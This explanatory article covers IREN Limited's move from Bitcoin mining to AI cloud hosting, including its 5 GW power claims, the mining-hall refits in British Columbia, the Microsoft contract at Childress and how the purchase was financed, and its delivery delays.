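# IREN: from Bitcoin mining to AI cloud, and its plan for 5 GW of power

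## From Bitcoin mining to renting out AI computers

IREN Limited is an Australian company that owns data centers in British Columbia and Texas and rents out the computers in them to businesses that train and run AI models. It built most of these sites to mine Bitcoin and is now removing the mining machines. In the year to June 2026, Bitcoin brought in $578.2 million and AI $128.8 million, according to IREN's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 27 August. AI revenue overtook Bitcoin revenue only in the last quarter of that year, at $70.5 million to $66.7 million.

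In May 2026 IREN (2026) announced a partnership with Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, to install Nvidia hardware in up to 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centers. Five gigawatts is roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. IREN says it has "secured" this much grid capacity, but the data centers that would use most of it haven't been built yet.

### Iris Energy, 2018 to 2024

Daniel and Will Roberts, two brothers who had worked at the Australian bank Macquarie, founded the company in Sydney in November 2018 as Iris Energy. Daniel Roberts recounted their reasoning on a results call in May 2026, transcribed in IREN's *Form 8-K* (2026) of the next day. He argued that people can take up a digital product almost overnight, while power, land and data centers take years to permit, finance and build. If he is right, a company that already holds land and a grid connection when demand jumps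 has what others can't add quickly.

This account has some early support, though founders' accounts tend to get tidier with time. In an undated trade profile, APAC CIO Outlook's *Iris Energy*, Daniel Roberts presented Bitcoin mining as a route to cheap high-performance computing when the company was still called Iris Energy. An early investor seems to have heard something similar. Grok, the family office of the software billionaire Mike Cannon-Brookes, liked the idea of data centers running on Canadian hydropower, according to a newspaper profile, The Nightly's *Iren*.

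IREN began with Bitcoin mining, which needs no customers and can use power in places where few other businesses want it. In its annual report for the year to June 2025 (*Form 10-K*), IREN describes looking for regions with surplus renewable power and shrinking industry. Its first site, at Canal Flats in British Columbia, had ties to a former sawmill. Mining began there in 2019, and IREN acquired the site in January 2020. Two more sites in the province, Mackenzie and Prince George, started up in 2022, and Childress in Texas followed in April 2023.

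IREN, then called Iris Energy, listed on Nasdaq in November 2021, close to the top of the crypto boom, and raised about $232 million. The next year its shares fell 96%, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Bankers Who Faced Wipeout Make $850 Million From AI Pivot* (2025). Some of its subsidiaries defaulted on equipment loans. The loans were "limited recourse", meaning that the lender could pursue the borrowing subsidiaries and their assets but had little claim on the parent. This helped the group survive. Litigation over the loans continued until 2025, when IREN reported a settlement.

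The company bought its first GPUs, the chips that run AI models, in 2023. It launched its AI cloud service in 2024 and took the name IREN that November. It is hard to tell from outside whether its original plan was working out or it was escaping a bad business, and both may be true. The shift seems to have been slow. IREN kept adding mining machines until June 2025, and in the year ending that month, AI brought in $16.4 million of its $501 million in revenue, about 3%.

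### What a Bitcoin mine and an AI data center have in common

A Bitcoin mine is a building full of machines that repeat a single calculation, a "hash", with different inputs. The first miner to get a result below the network's current target may add the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's ledger and collects newly issued bitcoins. In June 2025 the reward was 3.125 bitcoins about every ten minutes, or about 164,250 bitcoins a year for all miners together.

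A miner can expect a share of that total equal to its share of the world's hashing. IREN's machines could then do about 50 exahashes (billion billion hashes) a second, out of roughly 837 worldwide. That is 6%, or some 9,800 bitcoins a year if every machine ran nonstop. The network adjusts the difficulty about every two weeks to keep the ten-minute pace, so when a competitor adds machines, the total stays the same and everyone else's share shrinks. The reward also halves about every four years, next in 2028. Cheap electricity is one of the few lasting advantages a miner can have.

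Bitcoin miners therefore seek large grid connections in remote places, and AI data centers can use the same connections. Both businesses need land, a nearby high-voltage line, a substation to lower the voltage, and a contract that lets the site draw tens or hundreds of megawatts (MW; 1,000 MW make a gigawatt). IREN owns its land and electrical equipment, so it doesn't need a landlord's consent to change what it uses the power for.

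Much of the rest has to change, starting with the chips. Mining machines use ASICs, chips built for one task, so they cannot run AI models and have no use in a hall that IREN converts. In the year to June 2026, IREN wrote down $638.8 million of assets, mostly mining hardware it was retiring.

Cooling depends on how tightly the operator packs the chips. Mining halls are air-cooled, and some of Nvidia's current GPUs can run in a refitted air-cooled hall. The densest racks need liquid piped to the chips. IREN designed Horizon 1, its first liquid-cooled building at Childress, for racks of up to 200 kilowatts. A 200-kilowatt rack uses about as much power as 160 average American homes.

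A mining machine also works alone. It needs only a modest internet link to a mining pool, a service that combines the output of many miners and pays each for its contribution. Training a large AI model splits one job across thousands of GPUs that must constantly exchange results. The operator has to connect the racks with fast cables and switches, because a slow link can leave expensive chips idle.

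Bitcoin mining and AI cloud differ most in what happens when the power stops. A miner that switches off for an hour loses an hour's pay from the mining pool and very little else. In Texas, IREN benefits financially from this flexibility. It cuts its consumption when wholesale prices spike, is paid for being available to cut, and avoids the peak hours on which the grid operator bases part of its charges. An AI customer may lose work in progress, and IREN lists service credits, damages and contract termination as possible consequences of an interruption. In August 2025, IREN (2025) planned backup generators and uninterruptible power supplies (batteries that bridge the seconds before a generator starts) for all its GPUs. It also acknowledged in that year's annual report that AI work may require a different way of hedging electricity prices and may limit its ability to cut consumption, which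 is part of what makes a miner's power cheap.

These differences led to a lawsuit before IREN had much of an AI business. In October 2024 an investor sued the company in New York, alleging that it had marketed Childress as suitable for high-performance computing when the site lacked the necessary backup power and cooling. Whether or not IREN misled anyone, an AI data center generally needs backup power and cooling that a Bitcoin mine can do without.

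Finally, a Bitcoin miner has no customers in the ordinary sense. IREN's mining pools paid it in bitcoins every day, and either side could end the arrangement at any time. IREN sold the bitcoins for cash, usually the same day. An AI cloud company has to find customers, deliver on an agreed date and keep the machines running for the length of a contract. In mid-2025 IREN's contracts ran from on-demand use to three years, and it warned investors about depending on a few large customers. But its cloud income does not follow the Bitcoin price from day to day.

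### Gross and IT megawatts

Companies measure data centers in either gross megawatts or IT megawatts. Gross megawatts are all the power a site can draw. IT megawatts are the part that reaches the computers. The rest goes to cooling, losses in transformers and power supplies, and the building itself.

At Childress, the ratio of gross power to IT capacity is three to two. Horizons 1 to 4 have 50 MW of IT capacity each, or 200 MW in total, and IREN describes them as a 300 MW deployment. The ratio is the same for Horizons 5 and 6, which add 100 MW of IT capacity in the next phase. IREN puts that phase at 400 MW gross, including 250 MW of refitted mining halls, which leaves 150 MW for the two new buildings. These are design capacities, and actual overhead may well be lower on a mild day.

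IREN changed the units of its targets between May and August 2026. In May it aimed for 480 MW of AI capacity by the end of the year and 1,210 MW in the 2027 phase. In August the targets were about 0.3 GW and 0.8 GW, measured in IT megawatts. Dividing the May figures by 1.5 to convert them gives 320 MW and 807 MW, so the plan had hardly changed, even though the published figures fell by about a third. By the same conversion, 5 GW of grid capacity would run about 3.3 GW of computers.

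### How a large user gets power

A household that wants electricity asks for a meter. A user of several hundred megawatts can overload the lines of a whole region, so the grid company has to work out first whether it can serve the newcomer at all. The order of events varies from place to place, and permits and financing run alongside, but the usual sequence is this:

1. The developer gains control of a site by buying or leasing land, or by paying for an option on it, preferably near a high-voltage line.
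2. It sends the utility or grid operator a connection request that states how much power it wants, where and from when. A request commits the grid to nothing.
3. Grid engineers study the request. They model the network at times of high demand, and with a line or transformer out of service, to find out which upgrades the new load would require, what they would cost and how long they would take. One developer's result can depend on which of its neighbors go ahead, a problem that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, is trying to solve by studying many requests together.
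4. The two sides sign a connection agreement and the developer pays a deposit or posts security.
5. The developer and the utility build the substation and any new lines.
6. The utility energizes the substation, and from then on the site can draw power. It may not get the full amount at once, since some grid operators release it in stages.
7. The developer builds the data center, with its cooling, internal wiring and backup supply. This work can start before the substation is live.
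8. Technicians install the chips and the network between them, then test the whole system under load.
9. The customer runs its own tests and accepts the computers. IREN cautions that revenue builds up over the months after it delivers a data center, as testing and acceptance proceed.

A working Bitcoin mine has already been through the first six steps, which gives a former miner an advantage over a developer with an empty field. This is why IREN can fit GPUs into an old mining hall sooner than it can open a new campus. The advantage covers only the power that the mines were already using or had the right to use. For any additional power, IREN has to start from the first step, as other developers do.

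A company can hold a claim on a large amount of power for a small fraction of what it would cost to use it. By June 2025 IREN had paid $11.7 million in connection deposits for Sweetwater 1, a 1,400 MW site in Texas, or about $8,400 per megawatt. In August 2026 it raised $2.4 billion to cover 90% of the cost of GPUs for its air-cooled halls at Mackenzie, which implies a total cost of nearly $2.7 billion. IREN had sized those halls at 80 MW, so the GPUs cost about $33 million per megawatt, some 4,000 times the Sweetwater deposit. The deposit is far less than the full price of a connection, which also includes the substation.

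### When power counts as "secured"

No law or industry standard fixes the point in this sequence at which a company may call its power secured. The glossary in IREN's annual report for the year to June 2025 doesn't define "secured power". IREN uses more exact terms in the body of the report, where it describes its three Texas sites as having "executed grid connection agreements" and gives 2,910 MW as its "announced potential power capacity". That total comprises the three Texas sites (750, 1,400 and 600 MW) and the 160 MW already in use in British Columbia. It excludes a number of other sites that IREN was still working to develop. IREN held rights to these sites, some conditional and some unconditional, and thought they could support several more gigawatts.

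IREN has been less consistent in how it describes its power than in how it adds it up. On the results call that accompanied the report, transcribed in AllMind's *IREN Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, IREN described nearly 3 GW as "contracted grid-connected power", though neither Sweetwater site had a live connection at the time. In May 2026 Daniel Roberts told investors that the 5 GW was "not a pipeline number or an aspiration", but the company's press release that day referred to a "5GW global data center pipeline". The August results used "pipeline" again.

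In its May release, IREN listed its Australian projects separately from the 5 GW, describing them as still advancing toward a connection agreement. This implies that IREN counts power as secured once it has a signed agreement with the grid company, which is step four. That definition is defensible, since a signed agreement is worth much more than a request in a queue, but the five remaining steps include nearly all of the spending.

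In June 2025, 810 MW of the 2,910 MW had working data centers, almost all of them mining Bitcoin. Another 100 MW at Childress had no data center yet, and the 2,000 MW at Sweetwater had no connection. IREN was renting out about 1,900 GPUs. An eight-GPU server of that generation draws around 10 kilowatts, so its AI business used perhaps two or three megawatts.

A signed agreement also doesn't guarantee the amount of power. In August 2026, IREN warned that grid operators, regulators or governments could leave its "secured sites" with materially less power than it expects, deliver it too late, attach conditions to it, or not provide it at all. Companies routinely list remote risks, and this warning is not a forecast. But IREN also cited two specific developments, ERCOT's changes to how it approves large connections and an audit of data center projects that the governor of Texas has ordered.

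## British Columbia: refitting mining halls with AI chips

IREN's three sites in British Columbia can draw a combined 160 MW, about 3% of the 5 GW plan. The company first replaced mining machines with AI chips on a large scale at these sites. In its May 2026 results, IREN (2026) reported contracts worth about $0.5 billion of annualized run-rate revenue (ARR) at Prince George, one of the three. ARR is the hourly price of the GPUs under contract multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year, with no allowance for hours when they earn nothing. At the end of June, the GPUs in service across all of IREN's sites also had an ARR of roughly $0.5 billion, so nearly all of them were probably at Prince George.

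### How IREN converts a hall

IREN first removes the mining machines but keeps the land, grid connection, substation, building and site staff. It then refits the hall, installs racks of GPU servers, and adds the fast network and backup power that mining never needed. GPU servers are also more sensitive than mining machines to dust, temperature and humidity, so a refit usually includes better air filters and tighter climate control.

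Air cooling can work because a computer turns practically all of its electricity into heat, whatever it is calculating. A hall with 50 MW of mining machines already removes nearly 50 MW of heat by blowing air through them, and GPUs that draw the same power give off the same amount. But GPUs produce that heat in a smaller space, and air can carry away only a limited amount.

A cubic meter of air absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules for each degree Celsius it warms. If the air warms by 15 degrees as it passes through a rack, each cubic meter removes 18 kilojoules. A 40-kilowatt rack produces 40 kilojoules of heat a second, so it needs 2.2 cubic meters of air a second. The front of a standard rack measures about 1.2 square meters, so the air has to move at just under 2 meters a second, a brisk walking pace. At 200 kilowatts, the most that a rack in Horizon 1 can take, the air would have to move at more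 than 9 meters a second, or about 33 kilometers an hour.

An operator can therefore use air cooling if it puts only a few servers in each rack, which takes floor space that a former Bitcoin mine has. IREN's plan for 2026 was to run about 74,000 GPUs on 180 MW of capacity at its British Columbia sites and in old halls at Childress. That is 2.4 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of cooling and networking, or nearly 20 kilowatts for an eight-GPU server. A rack with two of these servers would need nearly 40 kilowatts.

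The drawback of air-cooled servers is that they connect fewer GPUs over the fastest links than the densest systems do. A typical one connects eight, while Nvidia's liquid-cooled GB300 rack connects 72, which suits the largest models better. Many customers don't need that, and IREN had no trouble finding customers for its air-cooled servers.

IREN also presents the refit as the quicker route. In IREN's transcript of the May results call, Daniel Roberts argues that air-cooled capacity can come online faster than liquid-cooled because the infrastructure and staff are already there. This is surely true of the building work, but less obvious for the whole project. In November 2025, IREN announced 40,000 more GPUs for Mackenzie and Canal Flats by the end of 2026. By May it had 80 MW ready for them at Mackenzie, but installation was only due to start in the second half of the year. Even on the original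 schedule, Mackenzie would have taken about 13 months from announcement to completion. Horizon 1, a new liquid-cooled building on bare ground, took about 14 months from the start of construction to handover. The refit saves IREN a great deal of construction, but when customers can start work depends at least as much on when the chips arrive and who pays for them.

### What was running by late 2026

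IREN started with **Prince George (50 MW)**. By May 2026 all of the site's air-cooled GPUs had arrived and were either working or being tested. On the August results call, Roberts described the air-cooled fleet as fully commissioned (IREN, *Q4 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). IREN also planned to install more than 4,500 GB300 GPUs in the site's liquid-cooled section, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Live* (2025). That is a little over 60 racks. Technicians were installing them in August, and IREN aimed to finish by the end of December.

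**Mackenzie (80 MW)** is the largest of the three sites and was some months behind the others. By August IREN had installed GPUs in the first two buildings and aimed to bring the rest into service by December too. According to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the July–September results, IREN's operating IT capacity rose from 41 to 93 MW over the quarter. Horizon 1 supplied 50 of the 52 added megawatts, leaving about two for everything else, so Mackenzie probably had little or nothing running at the end of September. In early November IREN still listed it as under construction.

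Mackenzie may miss its December date. In August IREN expected to have more than $4 billion of ARR in service by the end of 2026, including Mackenzie's share, but it has since moved that target to January 31, 2027. EconoTimes' *IREN Reports $200 Million in AI Cloud Revenue as Mining Income Slips* (2026) reported that the delay could run into February because of a design change a customer requested and the timing of suppliers' deliveries. The customer is Microsoft, so the design change affects Texas, but late deliveries could affect either Texas or Mackenzie. The January target still stood on December 4, according to EconoTimes' *IREN Targets More Than $4 Billion in ARR by Jan. 31, 2027* (2026).

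**Canal Flats (30 MW)**, where IREN began, has no large AI deployment yet, and its plan has changed twice. In November 2025, IREN planned to split the 40,000 GPUs between Canal Flats and Mackenzie by the end of 2026. In May 2026, it described Canal Flats as an air-cooled refit for the 2027 phase. By August, it had decided to use liquid cooling throughout and install GB300s to get more value from the same power. That is reasonable when customers will pay so much per megawatt, but it gives up the main attraction of an old mining hall, its existing cooling system.

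IREN expects to shut down effectively all of its mining by the end of December 2026. Unless the GPUs reach Canal Flats very early in 2027, the site will probably be mostly idle for a time. At mid-2025 rates, 30 MW of mining would bring in about $9 million a quarter, so the lost revenue would be small for a company of IREN's size.

### Revenue during the switch

The table shows revenue for the whole company, in millions of dollars, because IREN does not report British Columbia separately. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from the August results of IREN (2026), and the last row comes from EconoTimes. The split for October–December 2025 is calculated by subtracting mining revenue in the other three quarters from the year's mining total. Small differences are due to rounding.

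| Quarter | Bitcoin mining | AI cloud | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| July–September 2025 | 232.9 | 7.3 | 240.3 |
| October–December 2025 | 167.4 | 17.3 | 184.7 |
| January–March 2026 | 111.2 | 33.6 | 144.8 |
| April–June 2026 | 66.7 | 70.5 | 137.2 |
| July–September 2026 | 28 | 200 | 228 |

Total revenue fell by 43% over three quarters and then recovered most of the loss in one. Part of the fall came from the average Bitcoin price, which was lower in January–March than in the quarter before. IREN would have earned less even if it had kept every machine running. The rest came from refitting the halls, because IREN has to remove the mining machines before it can install GPUs, and new GPUs earn nothing during testing.

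Income also fell less than revenue, because a mining machine that is switched off uses no electricity. In January–March, revenue fell by $39.9 million from the previous quarter, but direct costs fell by $25.9 million, so the net cost of making room for AI chips was a modest $14 million.

The recovery came mainly from Horizon 1, which Microsoft accepted in August, rather than from British Columbia. But Prince George shows that the AI business needs far less power than mining to bring in the same revenue. At its contracted rate of $0.5 billion a year, the site would bring in about $125 million a quarter. This is more than half of what the entire company earned from mining in July–September 2025, with 6% of the power.

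### Writing off the mining machines

IREN recorded $140.4 million of impairments in January–March 2026, mainly on mining hardware that it was removing to make room for GPUs. When a company no longer expects to recover an asset's book value by using or selling it, it must lower that value and report the difference as a loss, called an impairment. Recording the loss took no cash, because IREN had already paid for the machines.

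The charge for April–June was much larger, at $552.5 million, or about four fifths of that quarter's $684.0 million loss. It consisted of $450.4 million in impairments, again mostly for mining hardware, and a $102.1 million write-down of machines IREN had put up for sale. The charge covers the old mining halls in Texas as well as those in British Columbia.

Without those two charges, IREN would still have lost about $140 million before tax. Its revenue of $137.2 million was barely more than its overheads, which had risen from $81.8 million to $128.3 million in a single quarter as it hired ahead of the AI revenue it expected. Direct costs, mostly electricity, were another $33.3 million, and depreciation, which spreads the cost of buildings and equipment over the years they are used, was $112.1 million. The write-downs of mining equipment should largely end once the last mining machines are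 gone, but the overheads will continue. In August the chief financial officer, Anthony Lewis, expected the cash part of overheads to rise by another $40–50 million in the following quarter. IREN lost $263 million in that quarter, even with AI revenue at $200 million.

IREN has raised little cash by selling used equipment. In the year to June 2026, it recorded charges of $749.4 million for impairments and for the falling value of equipment it was trying to sell. It received $23.8 million in cash from all sales of property and equipment during the same period, and still had $72.5 million of assets for sale at the end of June.

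Most of these machines were nearly new. In the year to June 2025, IREN spent $799.2 million on computer hardware. Most of that must have gone on mining machines, because the company had only about 1,900 GPUs at the end of that year. IREN is unlikely to have bought so many if it had expected to strip out its mines within 18 months. Mining still brought in $375.4 million more than its direct costs in the year to June 2026, about half of what IREN had spent on hardware the year before.

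The write-offs are small compared with the revenue expected from the GPUs that replace the mining machines. IREN wrote off $749.4 million, or about $0.9 million for each of the 810 MW it had in mid-2025. Prince George's contracts are worth about $10 million per megawatt a year, so a megawatt of new GPUs would bring in as much revenue as IREN wrote off per megawatt in roughly five weeks. A miner in this position has little reason to keep running its machines just because it paid a lot for them.

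### What a megawatt earns

IREN earned $232.9 million from mining in July–September 2025, or $932 million at an annual rate. Across 810 MW gross, that is about $1.15 million per megawatt a year. The Microsoft contract at Childress averages $1.94 billion a year and uses 300 MW gross, which is about $6.5 million per megawatt. AI brings in nearly six times as much for the same power, and the comparison is generous to mining, since the Bitcoin price later fell.

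The figure for Prince George is higher still, at $10 million. Some of the gap may come from Microsoft's terms, since it committed to a very large order for five years and such customers usually get a lower price. The Prince George figure is also ARR, and actual revenue may be well below it.

The GPUs for Mackenzie cost about $33 million per megawatt. In June 2025, IREN's land, substations, halls, mining machines and GPUs had a combined book value of $1.93 billion after depreciation, or $2.4 million per megawatt in use. The new GPUs therefore cost about 14 times as much per megawatt as the book value of those assets. These figures do not compare profit.

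Standard measures of margin leave out the cost of the GPUs, which is by far the largest expense of IREN's AI business. The business had a gross margin of 86% in July–September 2026, but that figure deducts only direct costs such as electricity.

The cost of the equipment can be estimated roughly from IREN's recent three-year contracts, which bring in more than $20 million a year for each IT megawatt. The company estimates that such a contract pays back the GPUs and the equipment around them in about two years. At exactly $20 million a year, one IT megawatt earns $60 million over the contract. Direct costs, at 14% of revenue, take $8.4 million and leave $51.6 million, or $17.2 million a year. If two years of that pay for the equipment, it cost $34.4 million. The third year's $17.2 million then has to cover interest, the building and head office before there is any profit.

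This is $3.8 million a year for each gross megawatt when spread over three years and converted at the Childress ratio of three to two. Mining at the 2025 rate left about $0.75 million after direct costs, before IREN had paid for the machines. AI therefore still earns much more on these assumptions, but IREN has to risk far more money. The contract is very profitable if IREN can still get a good price for the GPUs in a fourth and fifth year, but if customers have moved on to better chips by then, nearly all the profit has to come from that one remaining year.

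Bitcoin miners know this problem well, since new ASICs make old ones uneconomic every few years. For GPUs, the evidence so far is encouraging. After the end of September, IREN signed a contract for H100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, at twice the price in an earlier Prince George contract, according to 金融界. Rents for aging chips don't normally double, and this increase came from the same shortage of computing power that has raised all of IREN's prices. The price of its three-year contracts rose by about 125% between November 2025 and August 2026. The H100 contract shows that old chips keep their value while computing is scarce, but nobody yet knows what they would rent for in a glut.

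### British Columbia's limits on new connections

It has become hard to get more power in British Columbia for either Bitcoin mining or AI. In December 2022 the province told BC Hydro, the public utility that supplies most of the province, to stop connecting new Bitcoin mines for 18 months, and it later extended the freeze. The province argued that mines use a lot of electricity and create few jobs. In October 2025 it announced that it would make the ban on new mining connections permanent and limit AI companies to 300 MW every two years, which they would have to compete for, with another 100 MW for other data centers.

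These limits apply only to new connections, and IREN's three sites already had connections. The rules may even help IREN, because competitors can't build a new mine in the province and then convert it for AI.

They limit how far IREN can grow there. If it won an entire two-year AI allocation, it would gain power equal to about a fifth of the 1,400 MW it has at Sweetwater 1 in Texas. IREN's published plans for British Columbia involve only its existing sites. In August it proposed new liquid-cooled installations at all three during 2027, using what it called power headroom.

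The plans IREN set out in May already assigned all 160 MW, so the source of this headroom isn't obvious. Most likely, the halls draw less power than they are allowed to. The GPUs in a hall rarely all peak together, and the interior of British Columbia is cold enough for much of the year to keep the cooling load down. Roberts also mentioned an Nvidia tool that smooths the chips' power use, so more of them can safely run under the same limit. Measures like these could add useful revenue at Prince George, Mackenzie and Canal Flats, but the sites would remain far smaller than a gigawatt, and IREN has put its larger projects elsewhere.

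## Childress, Texas: building for Microsoft on a mining campus

IREN's campus at Childress, in the Texas Panhandle, can draw 750 MW, nearly five times as much as its three sites in British Columbia combined. It opened in 2023 as a Bitcoin mine, and IREN is now building liquid-cooled data centers beside the mining halls. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to pay about $9.7 billion to use computers in the first four of these buildings, Horizons 1 to 4. Microsoft accepted the first in August 2026. As of December 6, IREN had not announced handing over any of the other three.

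### How IREN divides the 750 MW

The table follows the plans IREN published in May 2026. We calculated the 50 MW for this year's refits by subtracting the 130 MW at Prince George and Mackenzie from the 180 MW of air-cooled GPUs IREN planned for 2026.

| Use | Gross MW | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---:|---|
| Horizon 1 | 75 | Running for Microsoft |
| Horizons 2 to 4 | 225 | No handover announced |
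| Mining halls to refit in 2026 | 50 | Air-cooled GPUs planned |
| Mining halls to refit in the 2027 phase | 250 | Air-cooled GPUs planned |
| Horizons 5 and 6 | 150 | Planned for the 2027 phase |
| **Total** | **750** | |

All of the campus's power is planned for uses other than mining. Nvidia is to rent GPUs that will use 60 MW of it, probably in the refitted halls.

Most of the power for Microsoft's four new Horizon buildings has to come from mining. In mid-2025, mining halls took up 650 MW of the campus's power, leaving 100 MW free. Horizon 1 fits within that 100 MW, but the four together need 300 MW, so IREN has to switch off at least 200 MW of mining to run them all at full load.

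A lack of power is unlikely to be causing the delays at Childress. IREN's mining revenue fell by 88% between July–September 2025 and the same quarter of 2026, partly because of a lower Bitcoin price, but the company has also been removing mining machines quickly. IREN had electricity at Childress years before it had the buildings and chips to use that power for AI.

### Why Microsoft's racks got new buildings

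Microsoft is renting Nvidia's 72-GPU GB300 racks. IREN (2026) said in a February release that it planned to have 140,000 GPUs by the end of the year, about 63,000 of them in British Columbia. That leaves roughly 77,000 for Microsoft, or about 1,070 racks. Dividing the 200 MW of IT capacity among them gives nearly 190 kilowatts per rack, including a share of the storage and networking. IREN designed the buildings for racks of 130 to 200 kilowatts.

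Air can't practically carry that much heat out of a single rack, but water can. Cooling a 130-kilowatt rack takes about 7,200 liters of air per second or about two liters of water per second, if either warms by 15 degrees Celsius. Horizon 1 uses "direct-to-chip" cooling, according to The Block's *IREN delivers first of four AI cloud deployments to Microsoft* (2026). Pumps push liquid through metal plates that sit on the chips, and the liquid then releases its heat outside the hall. The parts without plates still need some air cooling.

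A mining hall has none of the pipes, pumps or heat exchangers needed for liquid cooling, and its wiring serves racks that draw much less power. An operator could add this equipment, as IREN now intends to do at Canal Flats. At Childress, IREN had spare land, and building next door allowed it to keep mining Bitcoin for income in the old halls in the meantime.

The racks also have to work together, so IREN's hardware order for Microsoft includes InfiniBand, a type of network that moves data between them with very little delay. The network is the part of the design that a customer is most likely to have firm views about, because it determines how large a model the customer can train across the building.

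IREN started Horizon 1 around June 2025, about five months before Microsoft signed. At the time, it was still considering colocation, in which the tenant brings its own computers. Starting early saved months, but IREN had to choose the basic design before it knew who would use the building, and a customer that arrives halfway through construction may well want changes.

### The November 2025 contract

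IREN (2025) announced the Microsoft contract on November 3, 2025. The contract is worth about $9.7 billion and covers GB300 GPUs in Horizons 1 to 4, which have 200 MW of IT capacity. Its five-year term is an average, because IREN delivers the GPUs in batches, or tranches. The payments run into 2031, according to TechInformed's *Microsoft signs $9.7 billion IREN deal for Nvidia GB300 capacity*.

Microsoft pays $1.94 billion a year for about 77,000 GPUs, or roughly $25,200 per GPU. That is about $2.90 an hour for each GPU, whether or not Microsoft uses it. The price includes the building, electricity, network and staff.

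The contract now looks like a good deal for Microsoft, which pays $9.7 million a year per IT megawatt. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reported that IREN's finance chief, Anthony Lewis, put the price of five-year contracts in the latest quarter at about $17 million, and that the company announced a new one in November 2026 at about $22 million. Part of the difference comes from newer chips, which cost more and so bring in more per megawatt. Even so, IREN could probably rent out the same buildings today for a good deal more than Microsoft is paying.

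Despite the delays, Microsoft has little reason to give up a contract it signed before prices rose, provided it still needs the computers. If Microsoft did leave, IREN would have other customers to turn to, at least while the shortage lasts, but replacing Microsoft would not be simple because IREN has borrowed against its payments.

### How IREN paid for $5.8 billion of GPUs

IREN agreed to buy the GPUs and related equipment from Dell for about $5.8 billion, with deliveries in batches from March 2026. The price works out to about $75,000 per GPU, including its share of servers, cables, software and installation. IREN needed outside funding for the purchase because its total revenue in the year before the deal was only $501 million.

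Microsoft supplied a third of it. It pays 20% of each tranche's value before that tranche's delivery date, a total of $1,932.8 million. IREN repays the money as credits against the fees due after the 24th month, so the prepayment works as an interest-free loan of about one year's fees. Borrowing the same amount at 6% would cost IREN about $116 million a year. If IREN spreads the credits evenly over the last three years, Microsoft's cash payments in those years will be a third lower.

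Lenders supplied most of the rest. In February 2026 IREN announced a $3.6 billion loan for the Microsoft contract at an interest rate of less than 6%. The loan and the prepayment total $5.53 billion, or 95% of the cost. By August the interest rate was 6.0% before fees, and the loan and prepayment covered 96% of the cost.

The loan has two parts. One is a private placement, debt that IREN sold directly to large investors. The other is a delayed-draw loan, from which IREN takes money as needed. Both are investment grade, which means rating agencies consider default unlikely.

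IREN hardly fits that description, since it has a record of losses and its subsidiaries defaulted a few years ago. The lenders are relying on Microsoft's promise to pay. In August, IREN reported a rate of 9.0% on the $2.4 billion it had raised for GPUs at Mackenzie, where the customers are not investment grade. The difference of three percentage points would come to $108 million a year on $3.6 billion.

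Microsoft's credit doesn't protect the lenders or IREN if construction is late, because Microsoft owes fees only for GPUs it has accepted, while interest accrues on money already drawn. IREN's parent company also guaranteed the Dell purchase unconditionally, so Dell has a direct claim on the parent, which the lenders to IREN's mining subsidiaries did not have in 2022.

The loan and prepayment also do not cover the buildings. In November 2026 Lewis gave investors an example in which a megawatt of liquid-cooled capacity costs about $60 million, a third of it for the data center. At $20 million per megawatt, Horizons 1 to 4 would cost $4 billion. They may have cost much less, since IREN began them before the latest rise in prices, but it had to pay for them with its own cash and other financing.

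A rough calculation shows how much the contract leaves to pay for them, in billions of dollars over five years:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Fees from Microsoft | 9.7 |
| Direct costs, at 14% of revenue | −1.4 |
| GPUs and related equipment | −5.8 |
| Interest on the loan | −0.7 |
| **Left for buildings, overheads and profit** | **1.8** |

The 14% is the share for IREN's whole AI business in July–September 2026, and the interest assumes equal yearly payments over five years. On these assumptions, the contract pays back the cost of the GPUs in about three and a half years, compared with IREN's estimate of two years for its recent contracts. The money left over would cover less than half the cost of the buildings at Lewis's example price. The buildings should last much longer than five years, and the GPUs may still have some value by then. Most of the profit from Horizons 1 to 4 probably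 depends on what IREN can charge after 2031.

### When Microsoft has to start paying

Microsoft's payments begin when it accepts the computers. Sean (2026), in *GPU Cluster Acceptance, Explained*, went through the redacted contract that IREN filed with the US securities regulator and set out the procedure:

1. IREN runs its own tests first. These check the individual GPUs, their speed on two standard workloads, and how fast they exchange data with one another.
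2. Once a minimum number of GPUs is ready, Microsoft has five days to test them. If it doesn't respond in that time, it has accepted them.
3. If the GPUs fail, IREN has 15 business days to fix the problem, and the procedure starts again.
4. Microsoft's fees start when it has accepted the minimum number for that tranche. It pays nothing for GPUs it hasn't accepted.

The published version hides the minimum number and the scores needed to pass. Horizon 1 also passed a separate test by Nvidia, which gave it "Exemplar Cloud" status for the performance of its GB300 racks.

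Horizon 1 appears in IREN's accounts for July–September 2026. 金融界 split the quarter's $200 million of AI revenue into $135 million from services and $65 million from leasing. The leasing revenue probably came from Microsoft, which pays about $1.3 million a day for one Horizon building. At that rate, $65 million covers about seven weeks, and IREN handed over the building in mid-August, seven weeks before the quarter ended.

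Each late building delays about $40 million of IREN's revenue a month, or about $120 million for all three. If the five-year term runs from acceptance, IREN will still collect the fees, only later. But the GPUs will be older when Microsoft's contract ends, which reduces what IREN can charge for them afterward.

It is harder to tell whether IREN also owes Microsoft a penalty, because no daily or monthly charge for lateness is public. In August IREN warned that failing to deliver on schedule under its customer contracts could reduce or delay payments, make it liable for service credits or damages, or allow customers to terminate. The warning covers all its customers, but IREN presumably had Microsoft in mind, since Microsoft is its one very large customer. By December 6 there was no public sign that Microsoft had claimed damages or canceled any part of the contract.

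### Promised and actual delivery dates

IREN presented its control over construction as a reason to choose it. On its November 2025 results call, transcribed in *IREN Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, it argued that owning everything from the data center to the computers gave customers more certainty about delivery dates. This is how the dates have turned out:

| When | Expectation | Result by December 6, 2026 |
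|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Horizon 1 complete in late 2025 | Microsoft accepted it in August 2026 |
| November 2025 | GPUs for Horizons 1 to 4 delivered in phases through 2026 | One building of four handed over |
| February 2026 | Construction of all four "progressing to schedule" | As above |
| August 2026 | Horizons 2 to 4 delivered in October–December | None announced |
| August 2026 | More than $4 billion of ARR in service by December 31 | Target moved to January 31, 2027 |

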